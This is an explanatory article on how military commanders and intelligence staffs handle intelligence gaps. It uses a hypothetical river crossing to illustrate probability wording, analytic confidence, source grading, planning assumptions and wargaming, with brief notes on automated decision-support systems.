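# Intelligence Gaps in Military Decisions: How Commanders and Automated Systems Handle Uncertainty

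## What an intelligence gap is and how a headquarters decides

An intelligence gap is something a commander needs to know about the enemy or the surroundings but cannot establish from the available intelligence. The size of a garrison, the load a bridge can bear and the hour an enemy plans to attack can all be gaps. Military staffs have procedures for planning around them, and in recent years armed forces have given parts of that work to software that finds vehicles in images, merges reports and drafts plans.

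The definition depends on the difference between information and intelligence. The U.S. Marine Corps' doctrinal publication *Intelligence* (1997) describes information as unevaluated material, such as a photograph, a radio intercept or a prisoner's statement, and intelligence as the knowledge analysts build from it. A headquarters can therefore hold thousands of reports and still have a gap. The Marine Corps regards gaps as unavoidable in any fight against an enemy with a will of its own. A commander can usually ask friendly troops about their situation, but the enemy tries to hide or misrepresent its own.

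In a hypothetical example, a commander must take a force across a river at either a northern or a southern site. The enemy has a reserve, troops held back to strike whoever crosses, near one of the sites, but nobody in the commander's headquarters knows which one.

### The forms a gap can take

The simplest kind of gap is missing information, as when no patrol or drone has looked at the southern bank. Often the information is missing because of someone's choice about where to look. Before the 1991 ground attack into Kuwait, Marine commanders could not use most of their own means of gathering intelligence inside the country, and the higher agencies that controlled other sensors tended to give Marine questions too low a priority to answer them fully.

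A gap is easier to overlook when the information is outdated, because the headquarters does have a report. A photograph taken yesterday morning of the reserve in the northern woods does not show where the reserve is now. Ambiguous information is current but has more than one possible explanation. Fresh vehicle tracks near the southern site, for example, could come from the reserve or from a supply convoy. Contradictory reports cannot all be true, as when a prisoner places the reserve in the north and an intercepted message places it in the south on the same day.

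Deception produces reports that accurately describe what was seen but suggest something false. If the enemy parks dummy tanks in the northern woods, a drone will clearly and repeatedly record tank shapes there. The U.S. Marine Corps points out that even a captured copy of the enemy's plan may not establish what the enemy intends, since the enemy may have planted it.

The last kind of gap is a question nobody thought to ask. A staff that has spent a week studying the reserve may never have asked whether the enemy can open a dam upstream. The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 shows how damaging this kind of gap can be. Israeli intelligence knew its enemies' units, positions and weapons in detail and detected most of the preparations for war, yet the high command discounted an attack until eight hours before it began. Egypt had disguised its preparations by moving units back and forth along the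 front and using exercises as cover. But in the Marine Corps account, the more serious problem was Israel's belief that Egypt and Syria would attack only if they could conquer substantial territory, which they could not. Their aim was to create a diplomatic crisis that would end in their favour, a possibility the Israeli command did not seriously consider.

The remedy for a gap depends on its form. Another drone flight will replace an outdated photograph, but if the staff has mistaken dummy tanks for real ones, more flights over them will only make it more confident in the mistake.

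### Chance, ignorance and unknown odds

More information cannot remove all of a commander's uncertainty. A gun fired repeatedly at one aiming point scatters its shells, and a commander who has studied the gun can predict the pattern of the scatter but not where the next shell will land. Statisticians call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty. Uncertainty about the position of the enemy reserve is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, because the reserve is already somewhere and one good look would show where it is. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* (1997) similarly distinguishes unknowns about the enemy, the environment and the friendly situation from chance, meaning turns of events that nobody can reasonably foresee and neither side controls. A commander can use reconnaissance to reduce lack of knowledge but needs margins, such as spare boats and extra ammunition,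 to deal with chance.

Intelligence gaps also differ in whether the odds are known. If a manufacturer test-fires thousands of fuzes, an artillery officer can work from a known failure rate. No such record existed in 1950 for estimating whether China would enter the Korean War, a single decision by a single government. Economists, following Frank Knight, use "risk" for cases with known odds and "uncertainty" for cases without them, while soldiers use "risk" more loosely for anything that might harm the mission. An analyst in 1950 could still have estimated a probability, but it would have been based on judgement rather than a count of past cases.

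It is especially hard to assign probabilities to enemy intentions. The opposing commander may be undecided, change plans, or react to what the other side does in response to its own forecast. In October 1994, U.S. intelligence detected almost 80,000 Iraqi troops near the Kuwaiti border and warned of a possible invasion. The United States and its allies rushed in forces, and the Iraqi troops withdrew. The U.S. Marine Corps interprets the warning as correct, and as seeming wrong only because the response to it deterred the invasion. It also concedes that Saddam Hussein's actual intention will probably never be known, so there is no clear result against which to score a forecast of this kind.

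The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz held in *On War* that most information reaching a commander is contradictory, false or doubtful, so an officer must go by probability. He thought contradictory reports were the lucky case, because they prompt someone to examine them. Inexperienced officers do worse when false reports agree, each reinforcing the last, until they are rushed into a decision. Clausewitz also described friction, the countless small hindrances that separate real war from war on paper. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, and fog can keep a report from reaching the general, so a headquarters can have a gap even when one of its own scouts has seen the answer. He advised commanders to stand "like a rock" on their earlier convictions while alarms come and go. The Israeli command's conduct in October 1973 is a fair objection to that advice, since it stood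 firm on a conviction that was false.

### The river crossing in numbers

Suppose the intelligence staff judges from its reports that the reserve is in the north with probability 0.6 and in the south with probability 0.4. Suppose also that the commander values a crossing where the reserve is absent at 100 and one where it is present at 20, after accounting for losses.

| | Reserve in the north (0.6) | Reserve in the south (0.4) | Average value |
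|---|---|---|---|
| Cross in the north | 20 | 100 | 52 |
| Cross in the south | 100 | 20 | 68 |

To get each average, multiply the value of every outcome by its probability and add the results:

- South: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 60 + 8 = 68
- North: 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 12 + 40 = 52

On this measure the commander should cross in the south, but no actual crossing is worth 68. The force will find either an open bank or the reserve, and the southern crossing still has a 0.4 probability of meeting the reserve.

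The same calculation works for any probability. If *p* is the probability that the reserve is in the north, crossing in the south is worth 20 + 80*p* on average and crossing in the north is worth 100 − 80*p*, so the two are equal at *p* = 0.5. The commander can therefore choose well without an exact figure, given a sound reason to believe that the reserve is more likely to be in the north. The advantage of crossing in the south shrinks as *p* nears 0.5, and at *p* = 0.55 the averages are 64 and 56.

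The example is deliberately simple, assuming that the reserve stays where it is and that the values are certain. It also treats 0.6 as a plain number, although a figure based on one old photograph deserves less trust than the same figure based on a week of consistent sightings. This is why analysts state their confidence separately. Vincenzo Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, gives a historical reason for care with such calculations. In Vietnam, the U.S. Defense Department under Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead, and units inflated the counts to please their superiors. A later study by General Douglas Kinnard found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the measure effective. The river-crossing calculation is just as vulnerable to bad inputs, but it does show which inputs the choice depends on.

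### From the commander's task to the order, and back

Three parties in a headquarters carry out most of the decision process. The commander sets the direction, makes the decision and answers for it. The intelligence staff describes the enemy, the ground and the weather. The planning staff designs ways to carry out the mission and compares them.

The U.S. Army's *ATP 2-33.4* (2020), a manual for junior and mid-grade analysts, requires intelligence officers to separate confirmed facts from their own assessments and warns that they will never have all the information they want. It also advises them to check a single-source report against other reporting before the commander relies on it. The U.S. Marine Corps adds that intelligence officers should tell the commander what they don't know as well as what they do, so that the commander can judge which actions are worth the risk.

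NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) divides planning into seven steps: initiating the process, analyzing the mission, developing courses of action, analyzing them, comparing them, getting the commander's decision, and writing the plan. NATO wrote it mainly for headquarters above the level that would run a river crossing, but the outline applies at that lower level too.

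At initiation, a higher command assigns a task and the staff works out how much time it has. As a guide, the commander should decide within the first third of that time, so that subordinate units can make their own plans. With 36 hours until the crossing, the decision is due within 12, and any question about the reserve that takes longer to answer will still be unanswered when the commander decides.

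Planners find many of the gaps during mission analysis, when they establish what the task requires. They cover some with assumptions, which are unproven statements they treat as true so that planning can continue. They turn others into questions to investigate with patrols and sensors. A question the commander ranks as most important to a coming decision is a priority intelligence requirement, and "Is the reserve in the north or the south?" would be one. The staff may recommend items for the commander's list of critical information, but only the commander can approve them.

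The staff then develops courses of action, meaning candidate plans, and begins with the enemy's. NATO asks for the most likely enemy course and the most dangerous one. Here, the most likely is that the reserve waits in the north. The most dangerous, for a force that intends to cross in the south, is that the reserve waits there. The staff's own plans must then pass five tests, which NATO calls feasibility, acceptability, completeness and compliance, exclusivity, and suitability. A northern crossing that needs bridging equipment two days before the equipment can arrive fails the feasibility test. Exclusivity requires plans to differ enough to give the commander a real choice, so two southern crossings that start an hour apart fail that test.

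Analysis includes wargaming, in which officers play through each plan against the enemy's possible responses. With two crossing sites and two positions for the reserve, they play four games, one for each combination in the table above. NATO cautions that the results only reveal risks and opportunities and do not validate or invalidate a plan.

The commander chooses whether the staff compares plans using free text, one-word grades, numerical ratings or a ranking. The staff does not have to calculate an average value. It recommends the plan with the highest probability of success among those whose costs and risks the commander will accept, which may not be the plan with the highest average value. For example, a commander whose force could not survive a result of 20 might prefer a slower plan with a guaranteed value of 60, and NATO's procedure would allow this choice.

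At the decision briefing, the staff presents its recommendation and the assumptions behind it. The commander may accept a plan, change it, merge it with another or tell the staff to develop a new one. The commander should explain the reasons for the decision, including the risks accepted. The staff then turns the chosen plan into orders, with alternatives in case circumstances change.

Planning continues after the order goes out, so a gap that closes late can still change the plan, as it did before the Marine attack into Kuwait. In January 1991 Marine planners knew roughly how many Iraqi troops faced them but not how badly air attack had hurt them. They planned cautiously, with one division following the other through a single breach in the Iraqi defences. Then Iraqi forces attacked at Khafji, from 29 January to 1 February, and lost. Marines who fought there reported that the Iraqi soldiers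 were poorly trained and unmotivated, prisoners confirmed this impression, and Marine artillery raids drew no return fire. On 6 February the commander approved a new plan in which two divisions would attack at the same time, 40 kilometres apart. The decisive evidence came from an enemy attack rather than a collection plan. This is the Marine Corps' own account of one of its successes.

### Four kinds of automated system

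Software can be used at almost any step in this sequence, and the systems differ greatly. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a criticism of one type of military system often doesn't apply to another, and that people debating these systems should name the one they mean. Four kinds of system are enough to follow the river-crossing problem from a sensor to a draft plan.

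Fixed-rule systems are the oldest. Decision-support systems, software that analyses data and offers assessments or options to a human decision-maker, date back to the 1970s, and the early ones relied on intricate decision trees that their designers wrote by hand. A rule for the river might be to report the reserve as present if sensors count more than twenty armoured vehicles within five kilometres of a site. Anyone can read and dispute such a rule, but it gives no guidance in situations its writers did not foresee.

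Developers train an image classifier on large numbers of pictures until it can label objects such as tanks, aircraft or soldiers in new ones. At the river, a classifier would mark the vehicles it detects in drone footage of the northern woods. It analyzes only the footage, so it provides no information about a bank that no drone has filmed.

Data-fusion platforms bring many sources together. The U.S. Army defines "fusion" as consolidating, combining and correlating information, which analysts have long done by hand. Two examples are the U.S. military's Maven system and MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir. MetaConstellation draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. A platform at the river could put yesterday's photograph, today's tracks and the intercepted message on one map.

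Language models produce text in response to text. Vendors advertise them for drafting briefings and reports. Gallitelli examines an experimental system, COA-GPT, that generates courses of action for a staff to consider. A language model given the reports on the river could write the paragraph on enemy positions and then propose a plan for each crossing site.

Real products combine these kinds. Wood and colleagues, working largely from Palantir's description, report that MetaConstellation contains image models, alerts based on rules the user writes, and an interface that takes questions in plain English. When an officer asks it where the reserve is, the answer may depend on all three.

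## How analysts state likelihood and confidence

An intelligence officer who reports on the enemy reserve should give the commander both a likelihood and a level of analytic confidence. The likelihood is how probable it is that the reserve is in the north, and analytic confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that likelihood are. Intelligence agencies have been arguing about how to word likelihood since the 1950s, and they still disagree about what analytic confidence means.

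### Kent's odds table

Sherman Kent was a senior figure in the office that drafted National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgements of the American intelligence agencies. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, describes how the office discovered that readers misunderstood its estimates. In March 1951 an estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds that meant. Kent had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

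Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Their second table began with the numbers and had only five steps:

- almost certain: 93 percent, give or take about 6
- probable: 75 percent, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50 percent, give or take about 10
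- probably not: 30 percent, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7 percent, give or take about 5

They kept "possible" off the list. Analysts were to use it only for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, and they were not to add an adjective to it. The staff at the river could write that it is possible the enemy will open the dam upstream, and the commander would know to prepare for a flood without taking the word as a forecast.

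Kent found that customers seldom accepted such an answer. A planner who needed figures for Chinese missiles years into the future would insist that the experts supply them. Sometimes the office gave in but called the result "intelligence assumptions for planning". It once overprinted its tables in red in case someone separated the numbers from the warnings.

Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" resisted the table, arguing that fixed terms lose the flavour of phrases such as "may well". Kent admitted there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers. When the CIA later republished his essay, it noted that his efforts to quantify judgements of likelihood "did not prevail".

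### Three official scales

Fixed vocabularies returned after the intelligence failure that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that virtually all the intelligence organizations that afterwards set rules for stating probability chose a list of words tied to numerical ranges. The American list is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The British list, the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). A third list is in a draft edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*.

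| United States | United Kingdom | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Highly unlikely: below 10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | Even chance: 40–60% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% |
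| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Highly likely: above 90% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | |

The American, British and NATO scales differ, so allies working in the same headquarters can misread one another's estimates. A British analyst who means 85 percent will write "highly likely", which a colleague using NATO's table will read as more than 90 percent. A 42 percent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and an "even chance" on NATO's. The British scale has no term for a chance of exactly 50 percent.

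At the river, the staff put the chance that the reserve is in the south at 40 percent, which an American analyst would have to call "unlikely". A busy commander could easily take that word as a reason to stop considering the possibility, even though a reserve in the south would ruin a southern crossing. Kent similarly warned that "improbable" sounds much more negative than a 30 percent chance deserves.

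Even a reader who understands a probability word correctly learns only a range. The American "likely" means anything from 55 to 80 percent. With the values used earlier for the crossing, the south's advantage is 8 points at 55 percent and 48 points at 80 percent. The commander would cross in the south either way, but would have much more reason to check first at 55 percent.

### How readers interpret the words

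David Wark surveyed the meaning of such terms for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion article to Kent's. He found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about the rest. Later researchers have asked whether an official scale resolves the disagreement.

Readers mostly do not interpret likelihood terms as the American intelligence directive defines them unless the numerical range appears beside the word. In an online study, *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements containing the directive's terms. Some saw the range in brackets after each term, some could call up the official table by clicking or hovering over the term, and some got no help. On average, readers' interpretations matched the directive 66 percent of the time with the range in brackets and 32 percent of the time without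 help. Making the table available on request did little. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought the original scoring too harsh, so both percentages may be too low. The differences between formats remained when they re-analysed the data.

Analysts could also replace the words with numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2023) compared words, numbers and the two combined in an experiment with 1,202 participants. Both formats with numbers did better than words alone on three measures of agreement and helped readers distinguish low from high probabilities. They also reduced the "fifty-fifty blip", a cluster of answers at 50 percent from people who may only mean that they have no idea. Combining words with numbers brought no further benefit over numbers alone.

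Another approach is to build scales from the meanings people already attach to likelihood terms. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) did this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and readers understood their scales better than those then used by the U.S. National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. The British government says it drew on academic research to set its current probability bands as close as it could to an average reader's understanding.

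*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments in which verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers did the reverse. For example, "It is unlikely that the reserve is in the south" sounds like advice to go south. This gives intelligence staff a reason to prefer numbers, since the commander chooses the site.

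### The objection that numbers are falsely precise

The British government avoids numbers because most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look more exact than it is. Some practitioners think even the bands are too fine. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst recalls that only a tiny percentage of thousands of assessments used the directive's framework, and proposes four categories instead of seven. The writer overstates the problem by complaining that analysts must judge in five-point steps, since only the two outermost American bands are that narrow. The "unlikely" and "likely" bands are each 25 points wide.

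An analyst who finds "60 percent" too exact can write "50 to 70 percent", which is no more precise than a word from the scale and much harder to misread, so the objection is a weak argument against numbers in general. Another reason for clear statements, according to ODNI, is that only they can later be checked for accuracy.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that national security professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. This counters a more serious worry, that numbers make people reckless by making a guess look like a measurement. But when respondents had to assess probabilities themselves, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, particularly among the poorest assessors. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National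 Security Officials* (2025) reports that overconfidence is common among such officials. The findings on readers and assessors together favour giving commanders numbers and training the analysts who write them.

### Grading the source and the report

Long before an analyst reaches an overall judgement, someone has to decide how far to trust each report. Armed forces use a two-character code for this, which the British Admiralty's intelligence staff developed during the Second World War. The letter grades the source, and the number grades what the source has reported. NATO's version reads as follows:

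| How reliable the source is | How credible the report is |
|---|---|
| A: completely | 1: completely |
| B: usually | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

A report graded B2 is probably true and comes from a usually reliable source. The prisoner who says the reserve is in the north has no track record, so the letter is F. If the story is plausible but nothing else supports it, the full grade might be F3. The last grade on each scale, F or 6, is useful because it lets the evaluator decline to judge instead of choosing a middle grade.

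NATO tells evaluators to grade source and information independently, since a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular report is true. People find this hard and tend to give matching grades such as A1 and B2. With the dummy tanks in the northern woods, an evaluator may write A1 because the drone's camera is excellent and the pictures are sharp, but the camera's quality is no evidence that the tanks are real. The code also leaves out the age of a report, so yesterday's photograph keeps its grade after the reserve has driven away. This is one reason ODNI asks analysts to describe how current their sources are as well as how credible.

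Kent disliked the code because it put "possibly true" in the middle of its number scale, which made the phrase a rough statement of odds. He wanted to keep "possible" for cases in which nobody could give odds.

### Why 60 percent can mean two things

Unlike a grade, which applies to one report, analytic confidence applies to the whole judgement. Agencies usually express it as high, moderate or low. NATO reserves "high" for good information from several kinds of collection and uses "low" for fragmentary information or doubtful sources. When assessing confidence, British analysts consider the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also use confidence to indicate how susceptible a judgement is to change. The "confidence" score that an image classifier gives a detected tank is closer to a likelihood than to analytic confidence.

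Suppose two intelligence staffs each tell their commander that there is a 60 percent probability that the reserve is in the north. The first staff has low confidence in its estimate because it is based on one old photograph and general knowledge of how this enemy behaves. A patrol could reach the northern woods tonight, and the staff expects the patrol's report to move the estimate to either 90 percent or 15 percent.

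The second staff has high confidence because it has tracked the reserve for 30 nights and found it in the north on 18 of them, with no detectable pattern. The reserve moves each evening, too late for any patrol to report its new position. One more night of tracking would change the share of nights in the north from 60 percent to either 61 or 58 percent.

If the crossing must start now, the two commanders face the same choice, and the average values from the earlier table (68 for the south, 52 for the north) apply to both. If they have a night to spare, their positions differ:

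- Low confidence: there is a 0.6 chance that the estimate rises to 90 percent, in which case a southern crossing is worth 92, and a 0.4 chance that it falls to 15 percent, in which case a northern crossing is worth 88. On average, waiting for the patrol is worth 0.6 × 92 + 0.4 × 88 = 90.4.
- High confidence: the commander will cross in the south whether the estimate becomes 61 or 58 percent, so the average stays at 68.

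The first commander should therefore wait for the patrol unless the delay would lose more than 22.4 points. The second gains nothing by waiting. A report that gave only "60 percent" would not have shown this difference.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, call this property responsiveness to new information, and argue that using the single word "confidence" confuses it with two others. One is the reliability of the available evidence, or how far a judgement rests on facts about the case rather than the analyst's prior beliefs. The other is the range of reasonable opinion, or how far informed people could disagree.

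All three affected real decisions. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar was surely part of a Syrian weapons programme, but he gave the judgement with low confidence because he could not find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike, partly because such thin evidence could not justify a preemptive attack. The head of the CIA team searching for Osama bin Laden put the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at 95 percent, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60 percent. When President Obama asked why, Morell explained that his experience with Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama had waited for better information since the autumn of 2010, and he approved the raid in the spring of 2011 once the agencies had run out of ways to get it.

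To see whether officials respond to these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 students at the U.S. National War College, most of them mid-career officers, three hypothetical decisions. In one, analysts put the chance that hostages were in a compound at either 60 or 75 percent. The scenarios also varied in how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much the analysts disagreed, and whether more investigation could change their view. Each factor influenced the officials' answers, though the effect of reliable evidence on support for acting narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

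Responsiveness mattered most for the decision to wait. When the analysts agreed with one another and did not expect to change their minds, average support for gathering more information was 4.3 on a seven-point scale. It rose to 5.2 when they agreed but thought further work could change the assessment. When the analysts disagreed, officials wanted more information almost regardless of whether further work could change the assessment. The officials were responding to a paragraph in a survey, without the pressures of a real headquarters. Friedman and Zeckhauser also knew of no actual case in which officials had discussed all three properties together.

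The ordinary labels work less well than these spelled-out descriptions. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found that both intelligence analysts and lay readers conflated probability with confidence. Changing the confidence term shifted their best estimate more than it changed the width of the range around it. A commander may therefore read "likely, with low confidence" as "somewhat less likely". ODNI tries to limit the confusion by forbidding analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

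Specialists also disagree about which combinations of likelihood and confidence make sense. A National Intelligence University paper (2024), written in 2019, calls it nonsensical to say that an invasion is almost certain and then attach low confidence. Hayden's briefing on al-Kibar came close to doing so. Whether the combination makes sense depends on what confidence means. Near-certainty leaves little room for low confidence in the sense of expecting to change one's mind. If an analyst believes a claim is 95 percent likely to be true, there can be at most a one-in-ten chance that further work will lower the figure to 50, because even complete certainty in the other nine cases would only bring the average back to 95. But near-certainty is compatible with low confidence in the sense of having almost no direct evidence, which was Hayden's point.

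Analysts are safest when they say what the label stands for. ODNI requires them to explain the causes of their uncertainty, including gaps in knowledge, and where appropriate to name the indicators that would change that uncertainty. For the river, the first staff could give the commander three statements to act on: "The reserve is likely (about 60 percent) to be in the northern woods. Our confidence is low, because we rely on one photograph taken yesterday and nobody has looked at the southern bank. A patrol tonight could reverse this judgement."

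### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was still running chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes and expanding some of them. The United States invaded the following March, and searchers did not find the weapons.

It was never clear what the agencies meant by "high confidence." Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that it could have meant a probability of about 90 percent, or one of about 60 percent that most analysts endorsed. Those readings had very different implications for a war, yet hardly anyone in government or outside it asked which was meant. The National Intelligence University found that confidence levels in estimates of that period had no clear definition. The problem continued after the Iraq case. In *Looking at the Fine Print*, Wheaton identifies an estimate on Iran that expressed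 high confidence without giving a likelihood.

On either reading, the evidence did not justify the label. Analysts based the nuclear judgement on circumstantial signs, which they interpreted in light of Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. One was Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, which most agencies took as a sign that it meant to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The State Department's analysts disputed this in a dissent printed in the estimate. The published text did not make clear how much of the conclusion came from what analysts already believed about Saddam. The U.S. Senate later faulted the estimate for failing to "explain the details of the reporting" (Broniatowski, 2019, *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*).

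Morell later considered the analysts' failure to examine their own certainty a bigger mistake than their wrong conclusion: "they did not rigorously ask themselves how confident they were in their judgments". His view fits the record, though it is also convenient for someone from the agency concerned because it treats the error as procedural. A judgement of "probably, with low confidence, because we are mostly reasoning from his past conduct" would still have been wrong about the weapons, but it would have given policymakers a much weaker case for a preemptive war.

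Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007. It required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the term. Agencies then adopted different criteria, and the National Intelligence University observed in 2019 that most products appeared to default to "moderate". The 2015 version goes further on assumptions, the point that mattered most in 2002. Analysts should openly state any assumption that supports an argument or fills an important gap in the information, and explain how the judgement would be affected if the assumption were wrong.

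## How planners turn gaps into assumptions and alternative plans

Planners make assumptions so that the staff can keep working before anyone has established the facts, whereas analysts make them to support judgements about the enemy. If the staff at the river waited to learn where the enemy reserve was, it could not choose a site, load the boats or tell the artillery where to set up. It therefore writes down the assumption that the reserve is in the northern woods, and plans a southern crossing. The staff then has to remember that this is a guess and give the commander an alternative plan in case it is wrong.

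### What planners may assume

NATO accepts an assumption only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. At the river, it would be illogical to assume that the whole reserve is both in the northern woods and blocking the southern road, and unrealistic to assume that it has gone home. An assumption about the enemy commander's age is unnecessary because the plan would be the same regardless of age.

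A staff also may not assume away a critical problem. NATO forbids planners to assume that the enemy lacks a capability it has, or to credit their own side with unrealistic abilities or successes. "The reserve will not react to the crossing" breaks this rule, since the reserve's reaction is the main problem the plan must address. The rule is hard to apply in practice, because assuming that "the reserve is in the north" also removes a large problem for a force crossing in the south. That assumption is acceptable only if the staff keeps planning for the possibility that it is wrong.

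For this reason NATO treats every assumption as a possible source of risk, and requires planners to prepare an alternative (branch planning) when an assumption proves false. Elsewhere in the same doctrine, NATO tells planners to foresee such situations and have options ready. A force whose boats are already in the water would need those options, because it would be too late to start planning then. NATO also recommends sending a reconnaissance team into the area early, with a prioritised list of key assumptions to confirm. The staff at the river could follow this advice by making the reserve's position a priority intelligence requirement.

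The tests do not measure how likely an assumption is to be true. An assumption with a 95 percent chance of being true and one with a 60 percent chance can both pass, although planners need a much better alternative plan for the second. A staff could write the likelihood beside each assumption without losing anything.

Doctrine also binds commanders only loosely. NATO calls its doctrine descriptive and sets requirements in a separate planning policy. The main American publication on planning is *JP 5-0, Joint Planning*. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series*, joint doctrine is official advice, and the commander's judgement comes first in all situations. A commander who wants to believe something convenient can therefore overrule staff objections.

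### How an assumption becomes a fact on the way down

Headquarters at different levels need to share some assumptions, or they would prepare for different battles. So NATO tells operational planners to consider the assumptions they receive in strategic guidance. Each lower headquarters then does its own analysis, and may stop labeling an assumption as an assumption.

As part of that analysis, the staff fills in a three-column table. The first column lists factors, which are significant statements the staff knows to be true. The second states what each factor implies, and the third states what to do about it. In NATO's example, the factor is that the available seaports can handle only limited traffic. The staff deduces that the ports cannot take a rapid deployment of heavy forces, and concludes that it should send specialists ahead to expand them and have alternatives ready. The method works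 well if the first column contains only facts, because deductions from an assumption entered there look as certain as deductions from a fact.

Suppose the river force's headquarters writes, "We assume from yesterday's photograph that the enemy reserve is in the north." A brigade shortens this to "The enemy reserve is in the north." One of its battalions concludes that it will meet no tanks on the southern bank and puts its anti-tank missiles on the last boats. Nobody in the battalion knows that the photograph is a day old or that there is a 40 percent chance the reserve is in the south. A patrol that finds fresh tracks there may not bother to report them, because it does not know that the plan depends on there being no tanks nearby.

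Assumptions also accumulate. If three headquarters each add an independent assumption with an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Each headquarters might consider its own assumption safe, but the battalion that carries out the plan has about an even chance of relying on a false one. To prevent this, an order needs to repeat the basis for each assumption and the observation that would contradict it. So does a draft order that a language model writes from other headquarters' documents.

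### The most likely and the most dangerous enemy plan

Planners who have assumed an enemy's location still do not know what the enemy will do. NATO has the staff assess the full range of an adversary's possible activities before it identifies the most likely and most dangerous courses of action. If there are several adversaries, the intelligence staff does this for each one and, where appropriate, for all of them acting together.

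Planning against only one of the two enemy courses can go badly wrong. A commander who considered only the most likely course would cross in the south and have no plan if the reserve was there. One who considered only the danger in the south would cross in the north, where the reserve probably is, and get an average value of 52 instead of 68. NATO therefore has the staff rate each friendly plan against both enemy courses, including its expected effectiveness, cost and risk against each.

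The most dangerous enemy course of action depends partly on the friendly plan. For a force crossing in the north, the most dangerous position for the enemy reserve is also the most likely one. The staff describes the enemy's courses of action before designing its own, so it needs to review the "most likely" and "most dangerous" labels later.

Planners who focus on two enemy courses can also overlook a third, such as splitting the reserve between the sites. NATO advises planners to identify enemy courses from the adversary's point of view, which is good advice but hard to follow when they don't know what the adversary wants.

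### Wargaming by action, reaction and counteraction

NATO divides a wargame into cycles, each with a friendly action, an enemy reaction and a friendly counteraction. The friendly side moves first, but from a situation in which the enemy has the initiative. After each cycle, specialists and liaison officers from subordinate commands give their views, a referee decides the outcome, and scribes record the risks and opportunities that appeared. The next cycle starts from that outcome.

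At the river, the first cycle might run as follows:

- Action: the force launches its boats at the southern site at 04:00.
- Reaction: the officer playing the enemy sends the reserve south from the northern woods, a drive of two hours.
- Counteraction: the commander shells the road to slow it down.

The referee rules that half of the reserve reaches the southern bank by 06:30. The table of average values did not include this outcome because it was based on the reserve staying where it was. The staff now knows that it needs either a bridge across the river before 06:30 or a way to block the road. If the bridge is late, the commander must choose between reinforcing the troops on the far bank and bringing them back, so the staff now has to prepare for that decision too.

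NATO offers three ways to divide up a wargame. Playing it phase by phase matches how people naturally think, but players can get absorbed in tactical details or in a single phase. Playing it area by area suits large regions, but it takes a long time and leaves out how the areas affect one another. The third way is to focus on decisive conditions, which are events or circumstances that would give one side a marked advantage, such as a finished bridge. This takes less time and helps the staff find branch plans, but they may overlook the most likely and most dangerous enemy courses of action. A hurried staff would be drawn to this method, and would then have to make sure that someone still played the reserve in the south.

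A wargame cannot supply missing facts. If everyone in the room believes the reserve is slow, the officer playing the enemy will probably move it slowly. Computer models have the same weakness, and NATO warns that the quality of their results depends on the quality of their inputs.

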